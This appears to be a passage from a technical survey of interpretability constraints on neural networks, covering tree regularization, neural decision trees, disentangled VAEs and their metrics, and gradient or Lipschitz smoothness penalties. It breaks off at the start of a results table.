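Schaaf and colleagues also found that path length is an imperfect measure of readability. For a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms, one tree was as short as possible, with a single test for whether the mushroom had no odour, but it revealed almost nothing about the network. A tree with an average path length of 6.1 was more informative because it showed how several features combined. The trees could also change when the network was retrained. At one setting on the readmissions data, the trees from ten training runs all agreed on only 59% of patients.

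### Separate trees for separate regions

Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) concede in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* that, for a complicated task, there may be no small tree that copies the network well. They note that requiring 95% fidelity may rule out every tree a person could follow.

Their proposed solution is to use several trees. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, divide the inputs into regions that experts already treat differently, such as surgical and non-surgical patients, and fit a tree to the network's predictions in each. The penalty is the path length in the most complex region:

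$$\Omega(W) = \max_{r}\ \Omega_r(W).$$

Penalising the sum of the path lengths would be simpler, but the network could then reduce the penalty without simplifying its most complex region. If two regions have path lengths of 2 and 8, the network can cut the sum from 10 to 8 by predicting the same answer for everyone in the simpler region. A penalty on the maximum doesn't reward this change, because the maximum stays at 8. Using the exact maximum made training about nine times slower, because two regions could alternate as the most complex. Wu and colleagues therefore use an approximation that penalises a few of the most complex regions at once.

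They tested the method on artificial data with five regions, 250 training points and some wrong labels:

| Penalty | Test accuracy | Average path length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 17.9 |
| L2 | 85.5% | 16.1 |
| One tree for all inputs | 84.5% | 6.3 |
| One tree per region | 93.1% | 8.2 |

The regional penalty raised accuracy by ten points, partly because it used information the other methods lacked about where the true pattern changes. The regional networks were also the most accurate on four public datasets, but that comparison favored them. Wu and colleagues did not stop training early because they wanted to preserve the effects of overfitting, and this made the unconstrained baseline weaker than one a careful practitioner would use. Average fidelity was 89% across these four datasets and two clinical ones.

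Each region needs its own surrogate. Wu and colleagues found that even one surrogate was very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, which is consistent with the trouble Schaaf and colleagues had. Pruning the trees and fixing the random choices made while fitting them helped.

### Why not use the tree itself?

Wu and colleagues defend keeping the network even when a small tree copies it well, because a tree trained directly on the labels is less accurate. On speech, such a tree had an AUC of 0.867 with a path length of 59, while a penalised GRU had an AUC of 0.900 with a path length of 28.

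This comparison pairs the network's score, 0.900, with the length, 28, of a tree that agrees with the network about 85% of the time, so the tree's accuracy could be up to 15 percentage points lower than the network's. A fairer test would compare the copied tree with a directly trained tree of the same length. In the regional experiments, a network with a very strong penalty performs about as well as directly trained trees, so most of the network's advantage comes from cases in which it disagrees with its tree.

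A tree copied from a network may still be more useful to read than one trained directly on the data. Wu and colleagues showed a single tree of each kind, both for high-risk patients, to only one HIV specialist. The specialist preferred the copied tree because its tests included more genetic information about the virus, which helps in reasoning about drug resistance.

Neither kind of tree is much use for images if its tests apply to single pixels. Wu and colleagues leave such inputs to future work. Other researchers use an ordinary network to compute features, then feed those features to the tree.

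### A tree in place of the final layer

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) explains that a neural network with two hidden layers can reproduce any decision tree with $K$ leaves. The first layer has one unit for each of the tree's $K-1$ tests, and the second uses the results to identify the correct leaf. Replacing the yes-or-no tests with gradual ones lets gradient descent train the whole tree at once. The paper uses these trees only to explain other models post hoc.

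Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020), in *NBDT*, put a tree inside an image classifier, where it replaces the final linear layer. That layer has a list of weights for each class. They group classes with similar weights into pairs, then group the pairs, until they have a complete tree. Each internal node gets the average of the weights of the classes below it. The network compares its features with the weights at each node to assign a probability to each branch, and the probability of a class is the product along its path:

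$$p(k) = \prod_{i \in \text{path}(k)} p(\text{next node} \mid i).$$

Suppose the first node gives "animal" 0.55 and "vehicle" 0.45. Under "animal", cat and dog get 0.5 each, and under "vehicle", truck gets 0.9. A classic tree would choose "animal" and could no longer predict "truck". This tree instead multiplies the probabilities along each path, which gives 0.275 each for cat and dog and 0.405 for truck, so it predicts "truck". The multiplication makes the tree more accurate but harder to follow, because a reader has to check every path.

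The table gives accuracy for one network, ResNet18, and for three trees that use its features:

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Tree from the network's weights | Tree from WordNet | Classic decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 94.8% | 94.4% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.9% | 77.1% | 74.1% | 64.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 64.1% | 64.2% | 60.3% | 52.1% |

On full ImageNet, with a different network, accuracy fell from 77.2% to 76.6%, which means about 3% more errors. The higher accuracy on CIFAR-100 comes at least partly from an extra loss that trains the network to choose the right upper branches. When Wan and colleagues trained with this loss but kept the ordinary final layer, accuracy rose by up to two percentage points over the original network. The tree might be slightly less accurate than a network trained this way.

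The WordNet column shows how requiring human categories affects accuracy. WordNet is a dictionary that arranges nouns by meaning, so it places birds with cats. The network's weights group birds with planes, since both often appear against the sky. Following WordNet lowered accuracy by three to four points on the two datasets with more classes. But a tree built from the weights has unnamed nodes, and the names Wan and colleagues give them afterwards don't always fit. Still, some evidence suggests the names are meaningful. When shown a kind of animal absent from training, such as a turtle, the tree placed it in the right broad category at least eight percentage points more often than the ordinary network.

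Each node in this tree still uses all of the network's final features. *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees* (2021) replaces the classifier part of a trained network with a tree whose tests each combine only a few features, much as the sparse final layer of Wong and colleagues does for each class. Combining features makes the tree far smaller than one that tests them one at a time. Inspecting the few nonzero weights also shows which features to change to alter a classification. The fitting method greatly affects the accuracy of such trees. In the experiments by Wan and colleagues, OC1, an older algorithm for fitting trees with combined tests, reached 94.3% on CIFAR-10 but only 38.7% on CIFAR-100 and 15.6% on TinyImageNet.

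In *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (2020), the nodes contain learned prototypes, typical image parts such as a bird's beak. On photographs of bird species and car models, the tree was more accurate than ProtoPNet, an earlier prototype model without a tree, and used a tenth as many prototypes. The paper cites this result as a reason to doubt that interpretability must lower accuracy. But its claim to approach the accuracy of the best uninterpretable models is based on an ensemble of five trees, which suggests that a single tree does not come as close. To understand the ensemble's prediction, a reader has to follow five paths instead of one.

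### Trees without labels

The same idea works in unsupervised training. *Tree Variational Autoencoders* (Manduchi, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2023) builds on the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each input into a random latent vector and rebuilds the input from it. The paper's model, TreeVAE, arranges latent vectors in a binary tree, one per node, and learns the tree's shape from the data. Each input follows a path from the root to a leaf. According to *TreeDiffusion* (2024), the upper nodes should ideally separate inputs by their largest differences, leaving finer details to the nodes below.

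A tree suits data in which some properties apply only to some inputs, such as the number of wheels, which applies to vehicles but not to birds. A flat disentangled representation, with one dimension for each factor, would need a wheel dimension for birds too. A hierarchical one can keep that dimension in the vehicle branch. TreeVAE provides branches by arranging clusters in a tree, but this doesn't guarantee that each dimension within a node represents a single factor.

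The constraint did not reduce performance in the tests by Manduchi and colleagues. TreeVAE achieved a better lower bound on the log-likelihood, a measure of how probable the data are under the model, than comparable models that arrange their latent variables in a single chain. Part of this gain may come from extra capacity, since TreeVAE has a separate decoder at every leaf. Manduchi and colleagues credit these decoders with improving its performance.

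## Disentangled representations

In a disentangled representation, each dimension follows one factor of variation in the data, such as an object's position or colour. Most attempts to train for this property use the variational autoencoder (VAE), which needs no labels. The first drawback to check for is a blurrier reconstruction of the input. Accuracy can be measured only when someone uses the representation for a later task.

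### The VAE and the β-VAE

For each input $x$, a VAE's encoder outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for every latent dimension. It then draws a code $z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j\epsilon_j$, where $\epsilon_j$ is random noise, and a decoder rebuilds the input from the code. The β-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017, minimises the average over the data of

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[-\log p(x|z)] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

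The first term is the reconstruction error, where $p(x|z)$ is the probability that the decoder assigns to the true input. In the second term, $q(z|x)$ is the distribution of codes for that input, and $p(z)$ is the prior, a fixed distribution that is usually a standard Gaussian in every dimension. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $q(z|x)$ is from $p(z)$ and is zero only if they are identical. Setting $\beta = 1$ gives the ordinary VAE, and disentangling usually requires a larger value.

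With Gaussian codes, each dimension adds $\tfrac12(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - \ln\sigma_j^2 - 1)$ to the KL term. This is zero if $\mu_j = 0$ and $\sigma_j = 1$ for every input, but then the dimension is pure noise. To carry information, a dimension must spread out its means or reduce its noise, and both raise the penalty. Halving noise that is already small adds about 0.69 nats. At $\beta = 1$ that is worthwhile if it lowers the reconstruction error by more than 0.69 nats, but at $\beta = 4$ it must lower the error by almost 2.8 nats, so the network drops any detail that lowers it by less.

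In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) gave a model the true factors behind images of simple white shapes and found that it reproduced more detail as they raised the amount of information it could pass on from 0.5 to 25 nats. At 3.1 nats the model reproduced only the position of a blurry shape. It got the size right at 7.3 nats, the kind of shape at 15.4 and the rotation at 23.8. Position came first because misplacing a shape by a few pixels makes almost every pixel along its edge wrong.

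The same experiment suggests why the penalty might separate factors. Some factors need to be encoded more precisely than others. Because the encoder adds noise to each dimension independently, it can give two factors different precision only by putting them in different dimensions. In a test on images of a single blob, an ordinary VAE spread the blob's two coordinates over four dimensions, while a β-VAE with $\beta = 150$ used two.

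Burgess and colleagues also propose replacing the β-weighted penalty with $\gamma\,|\mathrm{KL} - C|$ and raising the target $C$ during training, which they say removes the earlier trade-off with reconstruction. The target sets the amount of information directly, much as Ramirez and colleagues recommend for constraints in general.

### What the KL term penalises

Raising β has two effects that the formula hides. Let $q(z)$ be the distribution of codes over the whole dataset. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, trace the trade-off to a known identity for the average KL term:

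$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\|p(z)\big) = I(x;z) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\|p(z)\big).$$

The mutual information $I(x;z)$ is how much the code reveals about the input. The other term is the mismatch between the overall distribution of codes and the prior. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, split the mismatch again:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\|p(z)\big) = \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big)}_{\text{total correlation}} + \sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_j)\|p(z_j)\big).$$

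To derive both lines at once, write

$$\log\frac{q(z|x)}{p(z)} = \log\frac{q(z|x)}{q(z)} + \log\frac{q(z)}{\prod_j q(z_j)} + \sum_j\log\frac{q(z_j)}{p(z_j)}$$

and average over inputs and codes. The denominators and numerators cancel as long as the prior treats its dimensions as independent.

Total correlation measures how much the dimensions depend on one another. Suppose a code has two standard Gaussian dimensions with a correlation of 0.9. The per-dimension terms are zero because each dimension matches the prior by itself. The total correlation is $-\tfrac12\ln(1 - 0.9^2)$, or about 0.83 nats.

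If disentangling means making the dimensions independent, total correlation is the part to reduce. But β multiplies all the parts, including $I(x;z)$, so a larger β also removes information about the input from the code. The decoder then fills in the missing details with an average, which looks blurry. Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017) note in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* that a very high β makes the code insensitive to the input. They penalise the covariance between dimensions instead and describe the resulting samples as equal in quality to a VAE's.

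### Penalising total correlation alone

FactorVAE, the method of Kim and Mnih, keeps the ordinary VAE objective and adds only

$$\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big).$$

Computing the total correlation exactly would require a pass through the whole dataset at every step, so FactorVAE estimates it with a second network. The method shuffles each dimension of the codes separately across a batch, which destroys any dependence between dimensions. The second network learns to distinguish real codes from shuffled ones, and the better it does this, the higher the estimate. The estimates were consistently too low, but the true total correlation still fell during training.

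Chen and colleagues' β-TCVAE has an equivalent objective, with its β equal to $1 + \gamma$. It estimates the total correlation from each batch with a weighting formula, so it needs no second network.

Kim and Mnih compared FactorVAE with the β-VAE on two sets of synthetic images. To score disentanglement, they held one factor fixed, varied the others, and found the dimension of the representation that changed least. The score is how often that dimension correctly identified the fixed factor. On flat shapes, the best average score was about 0.82 for FactorVAE and 0.73 for the β-VAE, both with a reconstruction error near 45. On coloured objects in a room, the best scores were similar, but the reconstruction error was 3,515 for FactorVAE and 3,570 for the β-VAE. FactorVAE's error was barely higher than an ordinary VAE's.

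A difference of 55 in 3,570 is 1.5%, but that percentage probably understates the difference, because the error is a cross-entropy over pixel values between 0 and 1. Like a language model's loss, its minimum is well above zero.

Chen and colleagues also found that the β-TCVAE achieves a better trade-off than the β-VAE between disentanglement and model quality, measured by the lower bound on the log-likelihood. At high β, the β-VAE's codes became much less useful, while the β-TCVAE's stayed more disentangled. On pictures of chairs, the β-TCVAE found two properties that the β-VAE had missed, the chair's material and the rotation of a swivel chair's legs. A network would give up such subtle properties first if the penalty also limited information. Removing the penalty on $I(x;z)$ altogether made no significant difference, so it seems that the ordinary VAE penalty is harmless and only the β-VAE's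 extra penalty hurts.

Low total correlation doesn't guarantee disentanglement, though. A code that ignores its input has a total correlation of zero, and so does a code in which all dimensions but one are noise. Independence is also the wrong target if the true factors are correlated. A code that perfectly tracked two factors with a correlation of 0.9 would have a total correlation of 0.83 nats and be penalized for it. Chen and colleagues tested their method on synthetic faces whose factors were correlated or otherwise dependent. It could still separate the factors, but fewer training runs succeeded.

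### Changing the prior

Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, argue that the β-VAE objective does not favor disentanglement, meaning dimensions that match the factors over dimensions that mix them. A standard Gaussian prior is the same in every direction, so rotating all the codes and having the decoder undo the rotation changes neither the reconstruction error nor the KL term. The β parameter controls how much the codes of different inputs overlap.

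This argument allows the encoder any Gaussian noise. Usually the noise must be independent in each dimension, and a rotation can break that restriction. Burgess and colleagues rely on this mechanism, and Mathieu and colleagues accept that β can have an indirect effect through it. Yet Mathieu and colleagues saw no gain from raising β on the flat shapes, even using Kim and Mnih's score, while Kim and Mnih's own best β-VAE on those images had $\beta = 4$. The two results are hard to reconcile, but Mathieu and colleagues' result deserves more weight because scores vary greatly between random seeds and they trained 100 networks per setting, compared with Kim and Mnih's ten.

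Their remedy is to choose a prior whose shape depends on direction. One version gives each dimension a different variance, either learned or taken from the main directions of variation in the dataset. A dimension with a larger variance can hold more information, so it tends to encode a more important factor. At a given reconstruction error, these priors produced clearly better disentanglement scores than the standard one, and learned variances did best. Another version uses a heavy-tailed distribution in each dimension. Heavier tails improved disentanglement with a small increase in reconstruction error, but very heavy tails lowered the score again.

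The same approach works for other structures. On small pictures of clothing, a prior under which most dimensions are near zero gave much sparser codes, generally without harming reconstruction. So most of the β-VAE's blurring comes from how it imposes disentanglement. However, these tests used small, simple images, and Mathieu and colleagues doubt that a few independent factors can describe complex data.

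### The DCI scores

A score should show how a representation fails as well as whether it fails. Eastwood and Williams (2018) proposed three measures, together called DCI, for data whose true factors are known. For each factor, they train a model to predict it from the code and record $R_{ij}$, the importance of code dimension $i$ for predicting factor $j$.

- **Disentanglement** asks whether each dimension serves one factor. For dimension $i$, take its importances as shares $P_{ij} = R_{ij}/\sum_k R_{ik}$. The score is one minus the entropy of these shares, scaled so that it is 1 if a single factor has everything and 0 if all factors share equally.
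- **Completeness** asks whether each factor sits in one dimension. It applies the same formula to the shares of the different dimensions in predicting factor $j$.
- **Informativeness** is how accurately the predictor recovers the factors.

Suppose a code has three dimensions, with position split equally between the first two and colour in the third. Disentanglement is 1 because no dimension mixes factors. Completeness, which here means that a factor occupies few dimensions, is 1 for colour but only 0.37 for position, an average of 0.68. It does not mean that the latent space has no gaps, or that a set of concepts contains everything needed to predict a label.

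Scores that combine these properties can conflict with DCI. The mutual information gap of Chen and colleagues finds the two dimensions that share the most information with a factor and subtracts the smaller amount of shared information from the larger. For position in the example, the gap is zero, even though its dimensions are perfectly disentangled. Kim and Mnih also show a β-VAE that scored 100% on an earlier measure without encoding the rotation of shapes, because a classifier could identify the missing factor by elimination.

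### Why unlabelled data cannot identify the factors

The rotation argument is a special case of a theorem in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019). The theorem shows that, for any set of two or more independent factors, infinitely many transformations mix all the factors together while leaving their overall distribution unchanged. A model built on the mixed factors generates the same data as a model built on the true ones, so no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two models. Learning the true factors requires some further assumption about the model or the data.

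Mathieu and colleagues accept the proof but dispute how much it matters in practice. Training a VAE does distinguish between the two models, because noise in the codes favours smooth representations, in which similar inputs have similar codes. With a suitable prior, a smoother and simpler representation gets a better training score than a scrambled one. This bias is the kind of further assumption the theorem requires, but they concede that it doesn't show that the favoured dimensions are the true factors.

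Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets and found that the random seed and hyperparameters affected disentanglement more than the choice of method. Chen and colleagues had already noticed that half of their β-TCVAE runs scored high, but the rest could still score badly. Researchers can't reliably identify the good runs without labels for the factors, so average scores are a poor guide to the single model that someone ends up using.

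### Performance on later tasks

Locatello and colleagues found that classifiers trained on more disentangled codes did not reliably need fewer labelled examples. They froze the codes and trained the classifiers with few or many examples to test the usual argument for accepting a blurrier reconstruction, which is that a disentangled code should make later tasks easier to learn.

In *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, van Steenkiste, Locatello and colleagues (2019) got a more favourable result on a harder kind of task. Their puzzles resemble Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which the solver works out the rule behind a grid of pictures and chooses the missing one. The researchers trained 3,600 reasoning networks on codes from 360 unsupervised models. Networks with more disentangled codes learned faster and from fewer examples. The puzzles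 suit a code with one factor per dimension because a rule such as "colour stays the same along each row" involves one factor at a time.

Nai, Wen and colleagues (2024) returned to the same type of puzzle in *Revisiting Disentanglement in Downstream Tasks* and concluded that disentanglement was unnecessary. Informativeness predicted performance better, and the two properties tend to occur together, which could explain the earlier benefit. This is plausible because a strong β-VAE penalty can remove a factor such as rotation from the code, and a network then can't solve a puzzle about rotation, however well the code separates the remaining factors. Isolating the effect of disentanglement requires comparing codes that hold the same information along different axes, and a flexible network can learn to undo a change of axes. The simulation by Lachapelle and colleagues is consistent with this, since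 disentangled factors helped only a sparse predictor with few examples.

There is less evidence from real data. In *Leveraging sparse and shared feature activations for disentangled representation learning*, Fumero, Wenzel and colleagues (2023) write that the expected benefits were partly confirmed on synthetic data but "did not materialize" in real problems. They attribute this to methods that don't scale. The choice of training task may also be responsible, since it made a large difference in the experiments by Li and colleagues.

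### Sparse features shared across tasks

Labels can supply the missing assumption without naming any factor. Like Lachapelle and colleagues, Fumero and colleagues train one encoder on many classification tasks, each of which should depend on only a few factors. Each task $t$ has its own linear classifier, whose weight on feature $m$ for class $c$ is $\phi_{t,c,m}$. The penalty is

$$\Omega = \frac{\lambda_1}{TC}\sum_{t,c,m}|\phi_{t,c,m}| \;-\; \lambda_2\sum_m p_m\ln p_m,$$

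where $T$ and $C$ are the numbers of tasks and classes, and $p_m$ is feature $m$'s share of the total absolute weight. The first part is an L1 penalty, which makes each task use few features. The second is the entropy of the shares, which is low when tasks use the same features.

The second part prevents duplicates. If two tasks depend on position, they might share one position feature, or the encoder might learn two copies and give each task its own. The L1 penalty is the same either way, but the entropy is zero with one shared feature and 0.69 with two copies.

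In each training step, the method fits the classifiers to one set of examples under this penalty, then adjusts the encoder to reduce the classifiers' error on a different set. The table compares the resulting model with an identical one trained without the penalty. The tasks were yes-or-no questions about a few factors, such as whether an image has a big object on the left.

| Dataset | DCI disentanglement, no penalty | DCI disentanglement, penalty | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, penalty |
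|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 16.6 | 69.9 | 94.4% | 95.8% |
| Shapes3D | 44.4 | 87.7 | 96.2% | 95.8% |
| SmallNORB | 16.5 | 55.8 | 96.1% | 95.6% |
| Cars | 60.5 | 92.3 | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Disentanglement rose sharply on all four datasets, with no consistent loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell on two datasets, by at most half a percentage point. Because accuracy was already high, these drops correspond to 11% and 13% more errors, while errors on dSprites fell by a quarter. The tasks were built to depend on few factors, so the constraint matched their true structure and should have added little approximation error.

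A separate experiment with three true factors and six available dimensions tested the two parts of the penalty. The DCI score was 27.8 with neither part, 71.9 with the L1 penalty alone and 98.8 with both. But when the push towards sharing was too strong, features collapsed into a few clusters and disentanglement failed.

Fumero and colleagues then tested on real data, under conditions that differed from those in training. Their baseline was a model trained in the ordinary way on the pooled data, with a new linear classifier fitted on top.

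| Test | Ordinary training | Sparse, shared features |
|---|---|---|
| PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches; one style left out of training) | 85.7% | 87.5% |
| VLCS (photographs from four collections, one left out) | 77.4% | 78.4% |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects, one style left out) | 67.5% | 70.9% |
| Waterbirds (birds on misleading backgrounds) | 81.3% | 90.5% |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides, familiar hospitals) | 93.2% | 93.2% |
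| Camelyon17 (tissue slides, new hospital) | 70.3% | 74.1% |

The Camelyon17 rows are the most informative, because accuracy did not fall under familiar conditions and rose by almost four points under new ones. A classifier that relies on few features is less able to use the background as well, and on Waterbirds, accuracy for land birds photographed over water rose from 52% to 73%.

These gains can't be confidently credited to disentanglement. Nobody knows the true factors of a tissue slide, so DCI scores couldn't be compared. The baseline also lacked the two-stage training on many small tasks, which might improve results by itself. A baseline with the same training but no penalty, like the one in the synthetic experiments, would separate the effect of the training from that of the penalty.

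### Datasets related by a tree

Related datasets can help in the same way as related tasks. In *Sparsity regularization via tree-structured environments for disentangled representations*, Layne, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) consider data from many cell types whose family tree is known. They assume that latent factors arise from gene activity in the same way in every cell type, but that the factors' effects on an outcome, such as a disease, differ between types. Closely related types should differ in the effects of only a few factors.

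The tree here describes how the datasets are related, and has nothing to do with a decision tree that makes predictions. Each cell type $e$ has a list of weights $w_e$, equal to the weights at the root of the tree plus the changes $\delta_a$ along the branches leading to $e$. Training minimises

$$\sum_e \big(w_e^\top \hat z - y\big)^2 + \lambda\sum_a\|\delta_a\|_0,$$

where $\hat z$ is the learned representation, $y$ is the outcome and $\|\delta_a\|_0$ counts the nonzero changes on branch $a$. As with the sparse predictors of Lachapelle and colleagues, mixing the factors usually turns zero entries into nonzero ones, so the penalty favours a disentangled code over a mixed one that predicts equally well. Layne and colleagues prove that this recovers the factors, up to order and scale, if each branch changes one effect at most and every factor's effect changes somewhere.

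In simulations with five factors, the average correlation between learned and true factors was 0.98 when every branch changed one effect. It was 0.52 when no effects changed, because the penalty then had no changes to use. Recovery declined gradually as branches changed more effects. *Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien, 2022) gives a theory for a related setting, in which sparse links between factors over time may separate some factors and leave others mixed.

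Recovery was harder with real gene activity. With 43 cell types and simulated outcomes, the correlation reached 0.61, compared with 0.51 when effects did not differ between types. This partial recovery still seemed to help prediction on cell types left out of training, where the squared error was 0.49 when the training types differed in one effect per branch and 1.10 when they didn't differ at all.

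The method also predicted far better than its baseline in the simulations, but that is weak evidence about how much accuracy is lost to the constraint, because the baseline used one set of weights for all the environments and could not represent the differences between them. An unconstrained baseline would give each environment its own weights, with no penalty on the changes. The accuracy gap between the method and such a baseline is still unmeasured.

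## Smoothness penalties in supervised networks

Unlike the constraints discussed so far, smoothness penalties directly penalize how fast a network's output changes with its input. That rate matters because many explanations of a prediction are local slopes, such as how much a slightly higher blood pressure would raise a patient's predicted risk. If the output jumps when the input barely changes, the slope at one point is a poor guide to the slope nearby, and two nearly identical patients get different explanations.

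Explanations can be unstable even when the output barely changes. For example, the function $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ stays within 0.01 of $x$, but its slope can change from 11 to −9 when $x$ moves by about 0.003. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) reports that faint noise on a handwritten digit changed an image classifier's predicted probability by at most 0.0001, yet considerably changed the explanations from popular post-hoc methods.

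One response is to average the explanation over nearby inputs. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, object that this may hide the network's real sensitivity to irrelevant background pixels. They instead make the network itself smoother, which removes the sensitivity but may lower accuracy.

### Three limits on the slope

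An input-gradient penalty discourages the loss from changing quickly as the input changes:

$$L_{\text{task}}(x, y) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x L_{\text{task}}(x, y)\|_2^2.$$

A Jacobian penalty acts on the scores $F_k(x)$ that the network gives each class before it converts them to probabilities:

$$L_{\text{task}}(x, y) + \lambda \sum_{k,d}\left(\frac{\partial F_k}{\partial x_d}\right)^2.$$

Both limit the slope only near the training examples. A Lipschitz bound limits it everywhere, by requiring a constant $K$ such that

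$$\|F(x) - F(x')\| \le K\,\|x - x'\| \quad \text{for all } x, x'.$$

For a network of linear layers and ReLUs, $K$ is at most the product $\prod_l \|W_l\|$, where $\|W_l\|$ is the largest factor by which layer $l$ can stretch a vector. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on such networks, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) warn that this product is usually far larger than $K$. Ten layers that can each double a vector give a bound of 1,024, even if no input is doubled by all ten. Designers therefore usually build every layer with a Lipschitz constant of 1.

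A known $K$ also guarantees that if the highest class score exceeds the next by $m$, no change to the input shorter than $m/(\sqrt{2}K)$ can alter the prediction. With $K = 1$ and scores of 2.0 and 1.3, that distance is about 0.5.

A logistic model with one input shows how the gradient penalty, the Jacobian penalty and the Lipschitz constant differ. It predicts label 1 with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-wx})$. For a true label $y$, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to $x$ is $(p-y)w$, so the gradient penalty is $\lambda w^2(p-y)^2$. The slope of the score $wx$ is $w$ everywhere, so the Jacobian penalty is $\lambda w^2$ and the Lipschitz constant is $|w|$. Suppose $w = 5$, $\lambda = 1$ and the true label is 1. The gradient penalty is then 0.001 at $x = 1$, where the prediction is confident and correct, 6.25 at $x = 0$, and 24.7 at $x = -1$, where the prediction is confident and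 wrong. The Jacobian penalty is 25 at all three points. The gradient penalty acts mainly on errors and uncertain predictions.

Suppose that $x$ is always 1 or −1 and that the label matches its sign 95% of the time. Without a penalty, the best weight is 2.94, which gives the more likely label a probability of 95%. The gradient penalty with $\lambda = 1$ lowers the best weight to about 1.6 and that probability to about 84%. The loss rises from 0.20 to 0.26 nats, but accuracy stays at 95% because every positive weight gives the same predictions. Accuracy falls only when a gentler slope moves the boundary between classes, which may happen when examples of different classes lie close together.

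### Self-explaining networks

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola built a network around the form of a linear model, but let the coefficients vary with the input:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \theta_i(x)\,h_i(x).$$

The $h_i(x)$ are a few concepts, or the raw inputs, and a neural network computes the coefficients $\theta_i(x)$. The explanation of a prediction is the list of concepts with their coefficients. Without a further constraint, this form is almost as flexible as any deep network and no easier to understand, because the coefficients can change completely from one input to the next.

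The product rule shows what could go wrong:

$$\nabla_x f = \sum_i \theta_i \nabla_x h_i + \sum_i h_i \nabla_x \theta_i.$$

Reading the coefficients as effects accounts for the first sum and ignores the second. If $h(x) = x$ and $\theta(x) = x$, for instance, then $f(x) = x^2$. At $x = 3$ the coefficient is 3 but the true slope is 6. The stability penalty is the length of the ignored part:

$$\Omega(x) = \Big\|\nabla_x f(x) - \sum_i \theta_i(x)\nabla_x h_i(x)\Big\|.$$

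On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 99.11% with no penalty ($\lambda = 0$) to 98.7% with the strongest penalty tried ($\lambda = 1$). The drop is only 0.4 points, but it means 46% more errors. A much weaker penalty, $\lambda = 0.0002$, already made the explanations visibly steadier.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured stability directly by searching near each input for the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the concepts. On breast-cancer data and on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal-risk scores, stronger penalties made explanations more stable but lowered accuracy, although the penalty also often raised accuracy, probably by acting as a regularizer. In one COMPAS example, a network trained with the penalty gave more consistent explanations than one trained without it for two people who differed only in whether the data recorded them as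 African American.

The self-explaining networks also gave much more stable explanations than the post-hoc methods did. If anything, the comparison favored the post-hoc methods, because the search for the self-explaining networks' worst case could use gradients, while the search for most of the other methods' worst cases had no gradients and was limited to 200 tries.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call the conflict between interpretability and performance a "false dichotomy", but their accuracy results don't establish this. Their network scored 82.0% on COMPAS, compared with 78.5% for logistic regression. Logistic regression is itself interpretable, so the comparison doesn't measure the gap to an unconstrained network. The MNIST experiment has a proper baseline, but MNIST is so easy that most constraints look harmless on it. Stability is only part of interpretability, since an explanation that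 was the same for every input would be perfectly stable but useless.

### Penalising gradients and activations

Ross and Doshi-Velez applied the input-gradient penalty, an idea from 1992, to classifiers of digits, letters and house numbers. They chose the penalty weight that made the networks most resistant to adversarial examples, among those that kept at least 97% of normal accuracy. On easy datasets this rule allows a large relative rise in errors, but they report that normal accuracy usually didn't differ significantly. Training took slightly more than twice as long per batch.

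Ross and Doshi-Velez mostly measured robustness. To test interpretability, they ran a pilot study in which 11 people looked at images altered to make a network choose a particular wrong digit. On MNIST, people found the network's mistake reasonable for 42% of the altered images when it was trained with the penalty and 26% when it was trained without it. For house numbers, the figures were 82% and 63%. Neither difference was statistically significant at the 5% level. The input gradients looked smoother and more sensible with the penalty, but Ross and Doshi-Velez judged this only by eye.

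Moshe, Fidel and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Interpretability via Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity*, did score the explanations. Their penalty covers the hidden units as well as the output, and uses random changes to the input in place of derivatives. Written in its simplest form, it is

$$\Omega = \sum_l \frac{1}{n_l}\sum_{j=1}^{n_l} \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|a_{lj}(x+\delta) - a_{lj}(x)|}{\epsilon},$$

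where $a_{lj}$ is the activation of unit $j$ in layer $l$, $n_l$ is the number of units in that layer, and $\delta$ is a random perturbation of length $\epsilon$. They compared it with a Jacobian penalty and with adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, using ten classes of ImageNet photographs. In the table, instability is the largest rate at which an explanation changed near an input. Faithfulness is higher when removing the pixels that an explanation marks as important has more effect on the prediction.

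| Network | Training | Accuracy | Instability | Faithfulness |
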